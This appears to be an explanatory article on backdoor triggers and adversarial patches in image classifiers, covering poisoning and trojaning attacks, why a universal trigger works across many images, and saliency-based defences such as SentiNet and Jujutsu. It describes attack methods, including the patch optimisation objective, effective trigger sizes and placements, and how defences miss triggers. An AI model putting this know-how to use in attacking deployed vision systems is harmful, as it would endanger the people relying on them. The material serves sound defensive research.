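# Localised Backdoor Triggers and the Salient Features They Rely On

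## What a localised universal attack is

A localised universal attack uses one small pattern, such as a sticker, to make an image classifier give wrong answers on many different pictures. In some cases the attacker has already planted a backdoor in the model, so that it works normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In other cases nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker has computed a pattern that exploits weaknesses it already had. One family of defences looks for the unusually strong effect that a small pattern must have on the model to override the rest of a picture.

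The best-known case involves a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Among the training images they mixed copies in which a stop sign carried a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, together with the label "speed limit". The finished network classified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs it averaged 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network with honest training. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a compromised network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, a paper on detecting such attacks, later ran the flower network on 145 stop signs and found that the sticker changed the answer on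 134 of them. (They give the wrong answer as "warning sign". The original results have "speed limit", as does a 2021 overview by Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*.)

A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign produces scores of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". The confidence in "stop" is then about 94%. If a sticker raises the speed-limit score to 7 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the answer becomes "speed limit" with about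 95% confidence, even though the evidence for "stop" is as strong as before.

The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, which the training process adjusts to reduce errors on a training set of labelled images. A buyer usually judges the finished model by its accuracy on other labelled images. That check misses a backdoor, because none of the buyer's images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed how little there is to notice in a 2017 experiment on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network, and sometimes below it. On digits with the extra pixel, the networks failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. Nearly a decade later, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026),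 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, still describe backdoors as dormant during normal testing. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

Researchers therefore measure a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the target class, the answer the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from this rate, while Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it over the whole test set. The difference matters when there are few classes. With three equally common classes, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 33% under the second definition.

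### Localised and universal

Chou and colleagues call an attack localised when it stays within one small contiguous part of the image, and universal when the attacker makes the pattern once and reuses it on many different images. Both properties suit the physical world, where an attacker can easily print a sticker but can't alter every pixel a camera records, and seldom knows what else will be in view. Most earlier attacks on classifiers changed every pixel by an amount too small to see and recalculated the changes for each image. Localised attacks usually allow the pixels inside their region to change by any amount.

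One formula covers the whole class. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the application of a trigger to an image x in this form:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here x′ is the altered image, d is the pattern and m is the mask, a grid holding one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The original pixel is unchanged where m is 0, replaced by the pattern where m is 1, and blended with the pattern in between. For example, if the original pixel has a brightness of 200, the pattern 40 and the mask a value of 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. An opaque sticker has a mask of only ones and zeros, while a semi-transparent stamp has values in between.

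"Localised" means that m is zero outside one small block, and "universal" means that m and d do not depend on x. If the sticker can appear anywhere in a scene, the block moves, rotates and scales with it, but the design stays the same.

Neither "localised" nor "universal" has a sharp limit. In their 2019 experiments, Wang and colleagues planted square triggers covering roughly 1% of the image, and also examined triggers from earlier work that covered 7%. Chou and colleagues tested a pattern that covered about a quarter of the image. Triggers also vary in the range of inputs they work on. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as one that sends arbitrary inputs from other classes to the target class, whereas the flower only had to work on any photograph of a stop sign. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker might limit a trigger in this way on purpose, to make it harder to detect.

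### Three routes to the same effect

Chou and colleagues describe three ways to mount a localised universal attack: poisoning the training data, altering the weights of a trained model, and computing a pattern that fools a model no one has tampered with.

The stop sign attack uses poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the target class. Ordinary training then picks up the association as it would any other reliable clue to a label. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked inside one of their traffic-sign networks and found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still keeps a rough map of the image. According to Abbasi and colleagues, poisoning remains the most intensively studied way of planting a backdoor in a vision model. But Vassilev,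 Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no cameras.

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to alter the finished model. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) changed the weights of a public face-recognition network without using the original training images. They designed a small semi-transparent stamp that strongly activated chosen neurons, then retrained the later layers to associate those neurons with the actor A.J. Buckley. In their demonstration, the network identified stamped photographs of three other people as Buckley, two with 99% confidence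 and one with 83%. Across five applications, including speech recognition and simulated driving, the altered models made on average 2.35% more errors on the original data.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues examined two of these altered face networks and found that patterns much smaller than the attacker's, in other parts of the image, also activated the backdoor. For the network with a square stamp, the values in their reconstructed mask added up to 311, compared with 3,481 for the stamp itself.

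An adversarial patch attacks a model without modifying it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) adjusted the pixels of a sticker until it produced the answer "toaster" on average over many images, positions, sizes and angles. They photographed a banana on a table, and a standard network labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the same network answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective. Chou and colleagues later filmed a printed copy of the patch next to a banana in various positions, and the undefended network misclassified all 541 frames.

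The distinction between planted and accidental weaknesses is not sharp. Reese and colleagues report "natural" trojans, which are mistaken shortcuts that a model picks up by accident from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger.

The three routes look alike when the model is used. Whoever runs it receives an image in which one small region overrides everything else, and the image need not reveal how the region came to have that power. Chou and colleagues take this as a reason to build a defence that does not depend on the attacker's method. The defender rarely knows the method beforehand, and the patterns may look too different from one another for a catalogue of known examples to help. A flower, a translucent rectangle and a garish toaster have no common appearance that a filter could search for, but they share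 an effect on the output that a defence can test for. Such a defence covers only patterns that have this effect. Abbasi and colleagues find that many classical tools work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that change from one input to the next.

### The assumption behind the defences

Chou and colleagues say that a localised universal attack depends on salient features to succeed, meaning features that "strongly affect the model's classification on many different inputs". This statement contains two claims, which a defence uses at different points.

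The concentration claim is that the trigger's influence sits in one place. Covering the flower should return the network's answer to "stop", while covering an equal area of sky should leave the answer unchanged. In one sense the claim has to be true, because the altered image differs from the original only inside the mask, so any change in the answer comes from there. It is still unclear whether a practical tool for measuring influence will identify that region, particularly when the attacker would prefer it to identify another.

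Persistence is the claim that the region keeps its influence when moved to another image. Suppose a defender cuts the region marked by m out of the suspect image x′ and pastes it in the same position onto a clean image z. The result is (1 − m) · z + m · x′. If the sticker is opaque, x′ is identical to the pattern d wherever m equals 1, so the defender has in effect applied the trigger to z. A universal trigger should then produce the target class again. Persistence therefore follows from the definition of the attack, as long as the defender has cut out the right region and the trigger works on images like z.

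Many harmless images also have a compact region that drives the model's answer, such as the face in a portrait or an ordinary stop sign, so a test for concentration alone would flag them as attacks. Persistence should separate the two, because a small everyday object seldom changes the answer when it is added to a picture of something else. This difference shrinks as objects get larger. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough picture of a real toaster will also make the model label other images "toaster", and they ask what should count as an attack at that point.

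Some assumption like this seems unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless one assumes something more about the attack. This makes sense because, in the poisoned training set, flowers on stop signs really did go with the label "speed limit". Khaddaj and colleagues made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which is similar to assuming that a trigger is highly salient.

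A pattern is "salient" in this sense if it dominates the network's output, whether or not a person would notice it. In another of the 2017 traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues put the same yellow square on signs and showed them to two networks. The clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while that of a network trained to give a wrong label whenever the square appeared fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The square was equally visible in both cases, but it dominated only the compromised network's output. The single bright pixel in the digit experiment was also salient in this sense, though few people would pay it much attention.

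Brown and colleagues deliberately separated the two properties. They described their patch as "extremely salient to a neural network", then disguised it with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, and found that it still kept much of its power to fool the classifier. Chou and colleagues concede that localised attacks are generally visible to the human eye, but many systems run without a person checking each image. Brown and colleagues add that even someone who notices the sticker may take it for art.

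### What a defender has to work with

Defenders often have little more than the finished model. Reese and colleagues say their programme focused on trained models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories, or adapt an existing one, and see little or none of the original training data. Adapting a model does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In 2017 Gu and colleagues took a compromised network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate when the original trigger was present. Later studies surveyed by Abbasi and colleagues found that backdoors in pre-trained models carry over broadly to classifiers built from them.

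Guo and colleagues distinguish white-box defences, which have access to the model's weights and the activity of individual neurons, from black-box defences, which have access only to its inputs and outputs. The usual way of locating a concentrated influence requires white-box access because it relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. Checking whether the influence persists on other images requires only the model's outputs.

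It also requires some clean images. Wang and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the defender has correctly labelled samples, the model, and the computing power to test it. Chou and colleagues observe that benign test images often come with a deployed model. If the supplier is the attacker, though, the attacker has seen those images too, so a defender is safer with held-out images from another source.

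A defender who trains the model in-house or can obtain its training set can also search that data for poisoned examples. This helps against only one of the three routes, data poisoning. Liu and colleagues altered a model's weights without access to the original training data, and an adversarial patch works on a network trained only on clean data.

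## Why one small trigger works on many different images

A trigger works on many images because the attacker used many images to make it. When an attacker poisons training data, the network has to fit hundreds or thousands of altered images that have little in common except the trigger. To make an adversarial patch, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the pattern until it succeeds on average over a large collection of images. Both methods favour a pattern whose effect outweighs the rest of the image.

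### How training gives a planted trigger its weight

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) write the loss of a poisoned training run as a mixture of two terms. With a small probability r, the loss compares the network's answer on an image carrying the trigger with the target class. Otherwise, it compares the answer on the unaltered image with the true label. In their experiments, r was 1%, and they pasted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger at a random place on 32 × 32 pixel images. Across 51 such triggers, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

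Suppose the relabelled pictures show dogs, ships and trucks, all now labelled "airplane". A dog's ears don't help the network predict that label, because nearly all the other dogs in the training set are still labelled "dog", but the trigger predicts it perfectly. Each relabelled picture therefore pushes the weights that respond to the trigger in the same direction, while the far more numerous clean pictures of dogs and ships counteract any change to the weights for those objects. Because the dog is still in the picture, the network can fit the new label only if the trigger outweighs the dog. Researchers call this reliance on an easy clue shortcut learning, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still gives it as the main explanation in the literature for why backdoors work.

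In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues measured the build-up directly. They put a small red square on 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave those images the attacker's label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of altered images varied between networks. The more altered images a network was trained on, the more strongly its output favoured the attacker's label on other pictures with the square. Its output on clean pictures did not change.

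For simple models, theorists can prove that something like this must happen. *AEVA* (2021) analyses a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It shows that as the number of poisoned examples grows, a search for the change that best fools the model ends up almost entirely on the trigger's pixels. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, if it is strong enough, and that the damage to the model's ordinary task stays limited. It also cites earlier research suggesting that the two tasks interfere so little because the weight changes that serve the backdoor are nearly at right angles to those that serve normal classification.

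*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a neuron that can change which feature it responds to during training. Poisoning turns the neuron into a trigger detector. When poisoned examples are rare, the detector's contribution to the target class's score is roughly proportional to πA⁴, where π is the share of poisoned examples and A is how far the trigger shifts an input. Doubling the shift therefore multiplies the contribution by 16, compared with two for doubling the share of poisoned examples. In a purely linear model, doubling the shift would multiply the contribution by only four.

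A stronger trigger during training does not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) points out that poisoned examples with a very strong trigger are easy to classify, which can reduce their influence on the weights, while a very weak trigger may have too little effect on them.

Liu and colleagues produced the same kind of detector more directly, by altering the weights of an already trained model. Their trigger works on new faces as long as it activates the chosen neurons in those images too.

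### How an adversarial patch comes to work anywhere

With an adversarial patch, the averaging happens in the design of the pattern. In 2017 Brown and colleagues defined the best patch as

p* = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The attacker can adjust only the patch p. A(p, x, l, t) is the picture made by pasting p onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the network gives the target class ŷ for that picture. E is the average over randomly drawn images, locations and transformations, and "argmax" means the patch for which this average is highest.

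Averaging over images makes the patch universal. A pattern that only works next to bananas scores badly, because most of the random images contain no banana. Averaging over locations and transformations makes the patch work across camera positions. The logarithm also helps, because it penalises failures heavily. An image on which the target already has a probability of 0.9 falls only 0.1 short of the maximum, but one on which the target has a probability of 0.01 falls 4.6 short. The score can therefore improve most on images where the patch still fails.

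Brown and colleagues suggest that one small patch can work on many images, even in a network that nobody has tampered with, because of how researchers set up image classification. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to report the most salient object. A patch can be more salient than any real object. Brown and colleagues therefore expected that a network that lists every object in a scene would respond to a toaster patch by adding a toaster to its list, without changing the rest.

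A patch can work on new images if they resemble the ones used to make it. In *Jujutsu*, which presents a defence against such patches, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) computed patches on 2,000 images and measured their success on different ones. Patches can also work on networks they weren't computed on. In 2017 Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four networks and used it on a fifth. They also tested a printed patch on a commercial image-recognition app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

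### How strong a universal trigger has to be

An invented example can show what a trigger needs to work on every image. In this example, the true class's score is ahead of the target's by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11 points on five images. The trigger adds the same number of points to the target's score on each image and changes nothing else.

| Image | Lead of the true class | With a 7-point trigger | With a 12-point trigger |
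|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | target ahead by 4 | target ahead by 9 |
| B | 5 | target ahead by 2 | target ahead by 7 |
| C | 6 | target ahead by 1 | target ahead by 6 |
| D | 8 | true class ahead by 1 | target ahead by 4 |
| E | 11 | true class ahead by 4 | target ahead by 1 |

The 7-point trigger flips three images and the 12-point trigger flips all five. In general, the attack success rate is the share of images whose lead is smaller than the trigger's contribution. To work on nearly every image, a trigger must outweigh the evidence in even the clearest ones.

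An attacker interested only in image A would need little more than 3 points. Brown and colleagues make a similar comparison with real attacks, citing a 2017 result in which changing one pixel out of 1,024 caused some wrong answer on most images when the attacker chose the pixel separately for each image. Their own patch had to produce one particular answer on all images and needed to be much larger.

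A trigger strong enough for image E is far stronger than necessary for image A. If no other class is close, the 12-point trigger gives the target 73% confidence on E and 99.99% on A. This surplus strength makes a universal trigger conspicuous to a defender. An attacker who limits the trigger to a few source classes needs less surplus strength.

Real networks are more complicated than this. A trigger may hide part of the object as well as add evidence for the target class, and its effect can depend on what surrounds it.

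### How far real triggers carry over

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested square patches at random positions on images from four datasets. Patch sizes are shares of the image's pixels, and the other figures are attack success rates.

| Images | 5% patch | 6% patch | 7% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of object) | 94.1% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| ImageNette (10 of those classes) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
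| CelebA (307 celebrities' faces) | 83.2% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

Smaller patches were left out because they no longer worked universally. On CelebA, shrinking the patch to 4% cut the success rate by more than 45%. The five-image example would lead us to expect this steepening drop if many faces have similar leads, because a slightly weaker patch then fails on many of them at once. In this range, patch size hardly affects the success rate on scenes, possibly because the scene classifier is right on only 54% of clean images, so its leads may be small to begin with.

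Planted triggers can be much smaller because the network has adapted to them. In *SoK*, the largest comparison, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks, varying the size, position and colour of a square trigger, the poisoning rate, the images and the architecture. Their largest square was 8% of the image's width and height, so it covered 0.64% of the image's area, about a tenth of what a 7% patch covers.

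The trigger's size affected the attack's success more than the poisoning rate did. With 1% of the training images poisoned, enlarging a black square in the bottom-right corner from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on one ResNet network from 40% to over 90%. On the older AlexNet, the success rate for handwritten digits stayed at around 10% for the two smaller sizes, which is what chance would give with ten classes under Abad and colleagues' definition, and reached up to 80% for the largest. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% towards 2% also generally helped the attacker, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. The stronger effect of size is consistent with the πA⁴ formula from 2026, although a square's width is not the same quantity as A.

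The best position for a trigger depended on the dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10, small triggers worked equally well in any corner but worse in the middle, where they overlap the object. Position hardly mattered for the largest triggers on these datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, triggers in the middle worked, but most of those in the corners had a success rate of around 0%.

These results concern where the attacker plants the trigger, not whether it still works after someone moves it. That depends on what the network saw in training. Qiao and colleagues pasted their triggers at random places from the start, as did Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) for one of the four patterns in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. On photographs of flowers, the two most effective triggers Truong and colleagues tried were a black square at random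 positions and one at a fixed position. A defender who pastes a suspect region onto another image is therefore safer keeping it in the same place.

A trigger's colour matters because it affects how much the trigger contrasts with the background. In the 2023 experiments, a white square in the corner of a digit image worked, but a black one did little because the background is already black. Most triggers failed in the corners of TinyImageNet pictures, but the largest green squares succeeded there up to 40% of the time.

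A network's architecture can determine whether a backdoor forms at all. The 2023 experiments took networks already trained on other images and retrained only some of their layers. VGG, a large network, was usually the easiest to compromise. AlexNet resisted the backdoor almost completely when only its last layer was retrained, but began to learn it when more of its final layers were retrained. Abad and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that this is partly due to the position of AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training. In 2020 Truong and colleagues also found wide variation between architectures. A trigger's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

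### A trigger is one more feature

A network gives weight to any pattern that predicts a label, whether or not that pattern is a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a trigger is another feature of the data. Many earlier defences treated poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. That approach works when statisticians can describe normal data, but nobody has such a description for photographs.

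In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on other things. The altered pictures were unusual but plausible, and all the labels in the training set were correct. In other cases, an attacker does not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and an earlier group found in 2019 that antlers push CIFAR-10 networks towards "deer".

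So every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and will fail where that assumption is false. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* describes two attacks by Qi and colleagues for which this assumption is false.

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, depends on how one measures strength. They let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength at k is

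s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the difference that one more example makes. The assumption is that, at a chosen fraction of the number of poisoned examples, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than any other feature that appears equally often.

The argument for this rests on the attack's success. The trigger does nothing without poisoned examples and works with all of them, so g starts low, ends high and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to pick out the planted one first.

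The assumption has a weak point, because it holds only if the rise happens at one particular place. In seven of eight experiments, the trigger's measured strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, scoring 97 or more on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. In the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the score was 61. Half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength fell to about zero. Training on random 30% samples raised the score to 99.

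That case also shows how strength differs from salience. Strength here means how much one more training example affects the network, and salience means how much part of an image affects the network's answer. In the eighth experiment, the trigger had almost no strength when strength was measured, yet it controlled the finished network's answers. Khaddaj and colleagues use strength to find poisoned training examples. A defender examining a suspect image needs evidence of salience, and evidence for either property is only indirect evidence for the other.

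The assumption that a backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data is harder to apply when natural objects can have a similar effect. In 2017, Brown and colleagues found that a picture of a real toaster was much less effective than their patch, which suggests that natural objects and triggers differ in degree. The tennis ball shows that the difference can be small. If the ball were the strongest feature in the data, a defence built on this assumption would flag it ahead of a planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues would accept that, because an attacker could exploit the ball as well. But "tennis ball" is a reasonable answer for a picture that now contains a tennis ball, while "cat" is a wrong answer for a dog in a hat. Telling these cases apart requires judging what the picture shows, which can't be done by measuring a feature's influence.

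### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

Training rewards the network for giving the target class when the trigger is present, but does not penalise it for responding to similar patterns unless the training data include them. When Qiao and colleagues tried to reconstruct a planted 3 × 3 trigger in 2019, each attempt gave a different pattern. The patterns formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the original.

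In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found larger substitute triggers without using the original trigger or the training data. In one network with five classes, the planted trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time and the best substitute 89.2%, though the two looked very different. Any network can have adversarial patches, so to check that the backdoor was responsible, they asked five people with basic knowledge of machine learning to make substitutes in the same way for a mix of poisoned and clean networks. These patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% on clean ones.

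Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for what these patterns have in common inside the network. They averaged the activity of a late layer over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction". They then gradually added this direction to the internal activity for 100 clean images, without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's normal effect, and approached 100% at its full effect. Some images switched to the target class much earlier than others, as in the invented example.

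They next searched for small changes to an image that would both produce the target class and move the network's activity in this direction. On a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a small white square, the new patterns succeeded on 99.8% of images, compared with 97.3% for the square. Two published methods of repairing backdoored CIFAR-10 networks cut the original triggers' success to between 8% and 21%, but new patterns still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images after these repairs.

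Each of the 2026 patterns, however, is a faint change to a whole image, computed for that image alone, so the patterns are neither localised nor universal. A standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well on the same CIFAR-10 network, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate does not prove that an attack uses the backdoor. They rely instead on the match with the backdoor direction as evidence. They tested clean networks only with the original triggers, not with the new search, so it is unclear how much of the success after repair is due to the backdoor. For small patches, the clean networks in the 2020 experiment are better evidence.

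These experiments suggest that a poisoned network learns an internal signal for the target class, which several patterns can produce, including the planted trigger. In 2020, Sun and colleagues found suspicious regions that mostly shared the planted trigger's colours but not its design, a hint that the signal doesn't depend on the exact pattern. Having several working patterns makes the backdoor easier to detect, because a defender can expose it without finding the attacker's own pattern, but harder to remove, because teaching the network to ignore one pattern may leave others working. A defence that examines how a region affects the network's output can catch a substitute sticker as readily as the original, but it can't cut out a faint change spread over the whole picture.

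## Finding the part of an image that drives the prediction

Before testing how a region affects the output, a defender has to choose the region. The simplest approach, occlusion, is to cover each part of the image in turn and see whether the prediction changes. A thorough search takes a lot of computation, because a 40-pixel square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 34,225 positions, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's size. The best-known defences of this kind therefore start with a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an input contributes to a given prediction. A defender who has the network's weights can compute one from gradients, which took 0.4 seconds per image in a 2018 test by Chou and colleagues.

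### How Grad-CAM works

The most direct saliency map is the gradient of a class's score with respect to each input pixel:

M_c(x) = ∂y_c / ∂x

Here y_c is the logit for class c. Each value in the map measures how much y_c would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. These maps are often noisy because the gradient can vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

Grad-CAM, the method Chou and colleagues chose, takes the gradients at a late convolutional layer instead. By that stage the network has turned the image into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one kind of pattern is present in each part of the picture. For every cell (i, j) of every feature map A_k, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to that cell. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map:

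α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Finally, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell and replaces negative values with zero:

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k ), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

If the class score were a weighted sum of all the cells, with one weight per feature map, then α_k A_k(i, j) would be exactly what cell (i, j) of map k adds to the score. The later layers of a real network are more complicated, so Grad-CAM approximates each cell's contribution.

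In an invented example, a sticker in the bottom right corner of a photograph of a dog makes the network predict "toaster". The layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 responds mainly to the sticker and map 2 to fur. The gradients of the "toaster" score in map 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.5. In map 2 they are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which average −0.2.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Grad-CAM for "toaster" |
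|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The peak is in the corner containing the sticker. The two cells on the left are negative because fur lowers the "toaster" score, and Grad-CAM sets them to zero so that the heatmap shows only what supports the class. The top right cell has a weaker positive value because map 1 also responds a little to something harmless there, such as a shiny collar. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

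### Subtracting the other objects

A Grad-CAM map often covers more than the trigger. In 2018, for example, Chou and colleagues found that the altered face-recognition network's map for a stamped photograph covered both the stamp and the person's face. Their defence, SentiNet, tries to remove the harmless part of the map by working out which other classes the network might have assigned to the picture.

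SentiNet begins with selective search, an algorithm that uses patterns and edges to propose regions of an image that may contain objects. The network classifies each region separately, so a region that contains no part of the trigger may receive the label the picture would have had without the attack. SentiNet keeps the k most confident labels that differ from the network's label for the whole image. Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly higher than the average number of classes in a picture. They used k = 2 for ImageNet, where that average is about 1.5.

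SentiNet next computes a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer and one for each of these other classes. It turns each map into a mask by keeping the cells above 15% of that map's maximum. It then subtracts the mask for each of the other classes separately from the mask for the network's answer, removing the regions the two share. SentiNet also keeps the original mask, so k = 2 gives three candidate masks to test.

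In the example, 15% of the peak is 0.3, so the "toaster" mask contains both cells on the right. Suppose the model classifies one of the regions as "dog", and the weights for "dog" are −0.1 for map 1 and 0.6 for map 2. The "dog" map then has the values 1.8 and 0.4 in the top row and 1.2 and 0 in the bottom row. Its threshold is 0.27, so its mask contains every cell except the bottom right. Subtracting this mask from the "toaster" mask leaves only the bottom-right cell, which contains the sticker.

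In 2023 Chen and colleagues pointed out that subtraction can also delete the trigger if it lies in a region that the maps for several classes share. In the example, this happens if the weight of map 1 for "dog" is +0.1 instead of −0.1. The sticker's cell then has a value of 0.4 in the "dog" map and passes the threshold, so the "dog" mask covers the whole image and nothing is left after the subtraction. The sticker still contributes five times as much to "toaster" as to "dog", but the masks lose this difference because they record only whether a cell passed its threshold. An overlap seems especially likely when the sticker is on the object itself, like the flower on the stop sign.

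Chen and colleagues give this as the reason SentiNet detected only 73% of attacks in their comparison, while their own defence detected 97%. It may not explain the whole gap, because SentiNet's published algorithm also tests the original mask. That mask still contains the patch, although it may include so much of the rest of the picture that the test result is less clear.

### Looking for the densest region

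Jujutsu, the defence that Chen and colleagues built, doesn't compare classes. It returns to gradients at the level of pixels and reduces the noise with a method called SmoothGrad:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with new random noise ε for each of the n copies

The defender makes copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. Averaging largely cancels the fluctuations that differ between copies and keeps the gradients they all share. Chen and colleagues normally used 50 copies but found that five gave much the same map.

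The highest point of this map could still be a single pixel on a harmless object. Jujutsu therefore applies an average filter, which replaces each value with the mean of the values in a 51 × 51 window around it. If a harmless pixel has a value of 100 and everything near it is zero, filtering reduces its value to 100/2,601, or about 0.04. A patch that fills the window with values of 10 still has a value of 10 at its centre. Chen and colleagues expected a patch to have high values packed closely together like this, because it has to outweigh the rest of any picture it appears in. In their tests, the defence caught many more attacks with the filter than without it.

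Jujutsu then draws a square box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image, and treats its contents as the suspect region.

The window and the box both depend on a guess about the trigger's size. On a 224 × 224 image, a common input size, the smallest patches in the main 2023 tests would be about 50 pixels wide, almost exactly as wide as the window. Even the largest planted squares in the 2023 comparison of backdoored networks would fill only about an eighth of the window, so the filter would weaken their signal considerably. Patches can also be too large for the box. When Chen and colleagues filmed a printed patch next to a phone, they had to enlarge the box to 142 pixels on each side, and they knew the patch's size, which a defender usually won't. For patches that aren't square, Chen and colleagues suggest trying boxes of several shapes and raising the alarm if any of them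 contains an attack.

### How localisation goes wrong

A saliency map can be inaccurate even when no attacker has manipulated it. One cause is a small feature layer. In Chou and colleagues' 2018 tests, Grad-CAM had a 12 × 12 grid for the poisoned traffic-sign network and a 16 × 16 grid for the face network, so each cell covered about 0.7% of the image instead of 0.4%. With cells this coarse, the mask tends to include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. When the defender pastes the masked region onto other images, some of this harmless content is included and makes the result less clear. Chou and colleagues think this probably explains why SentiNet detected 85% of attacks on the traffic-sign network and 99% on the face network.

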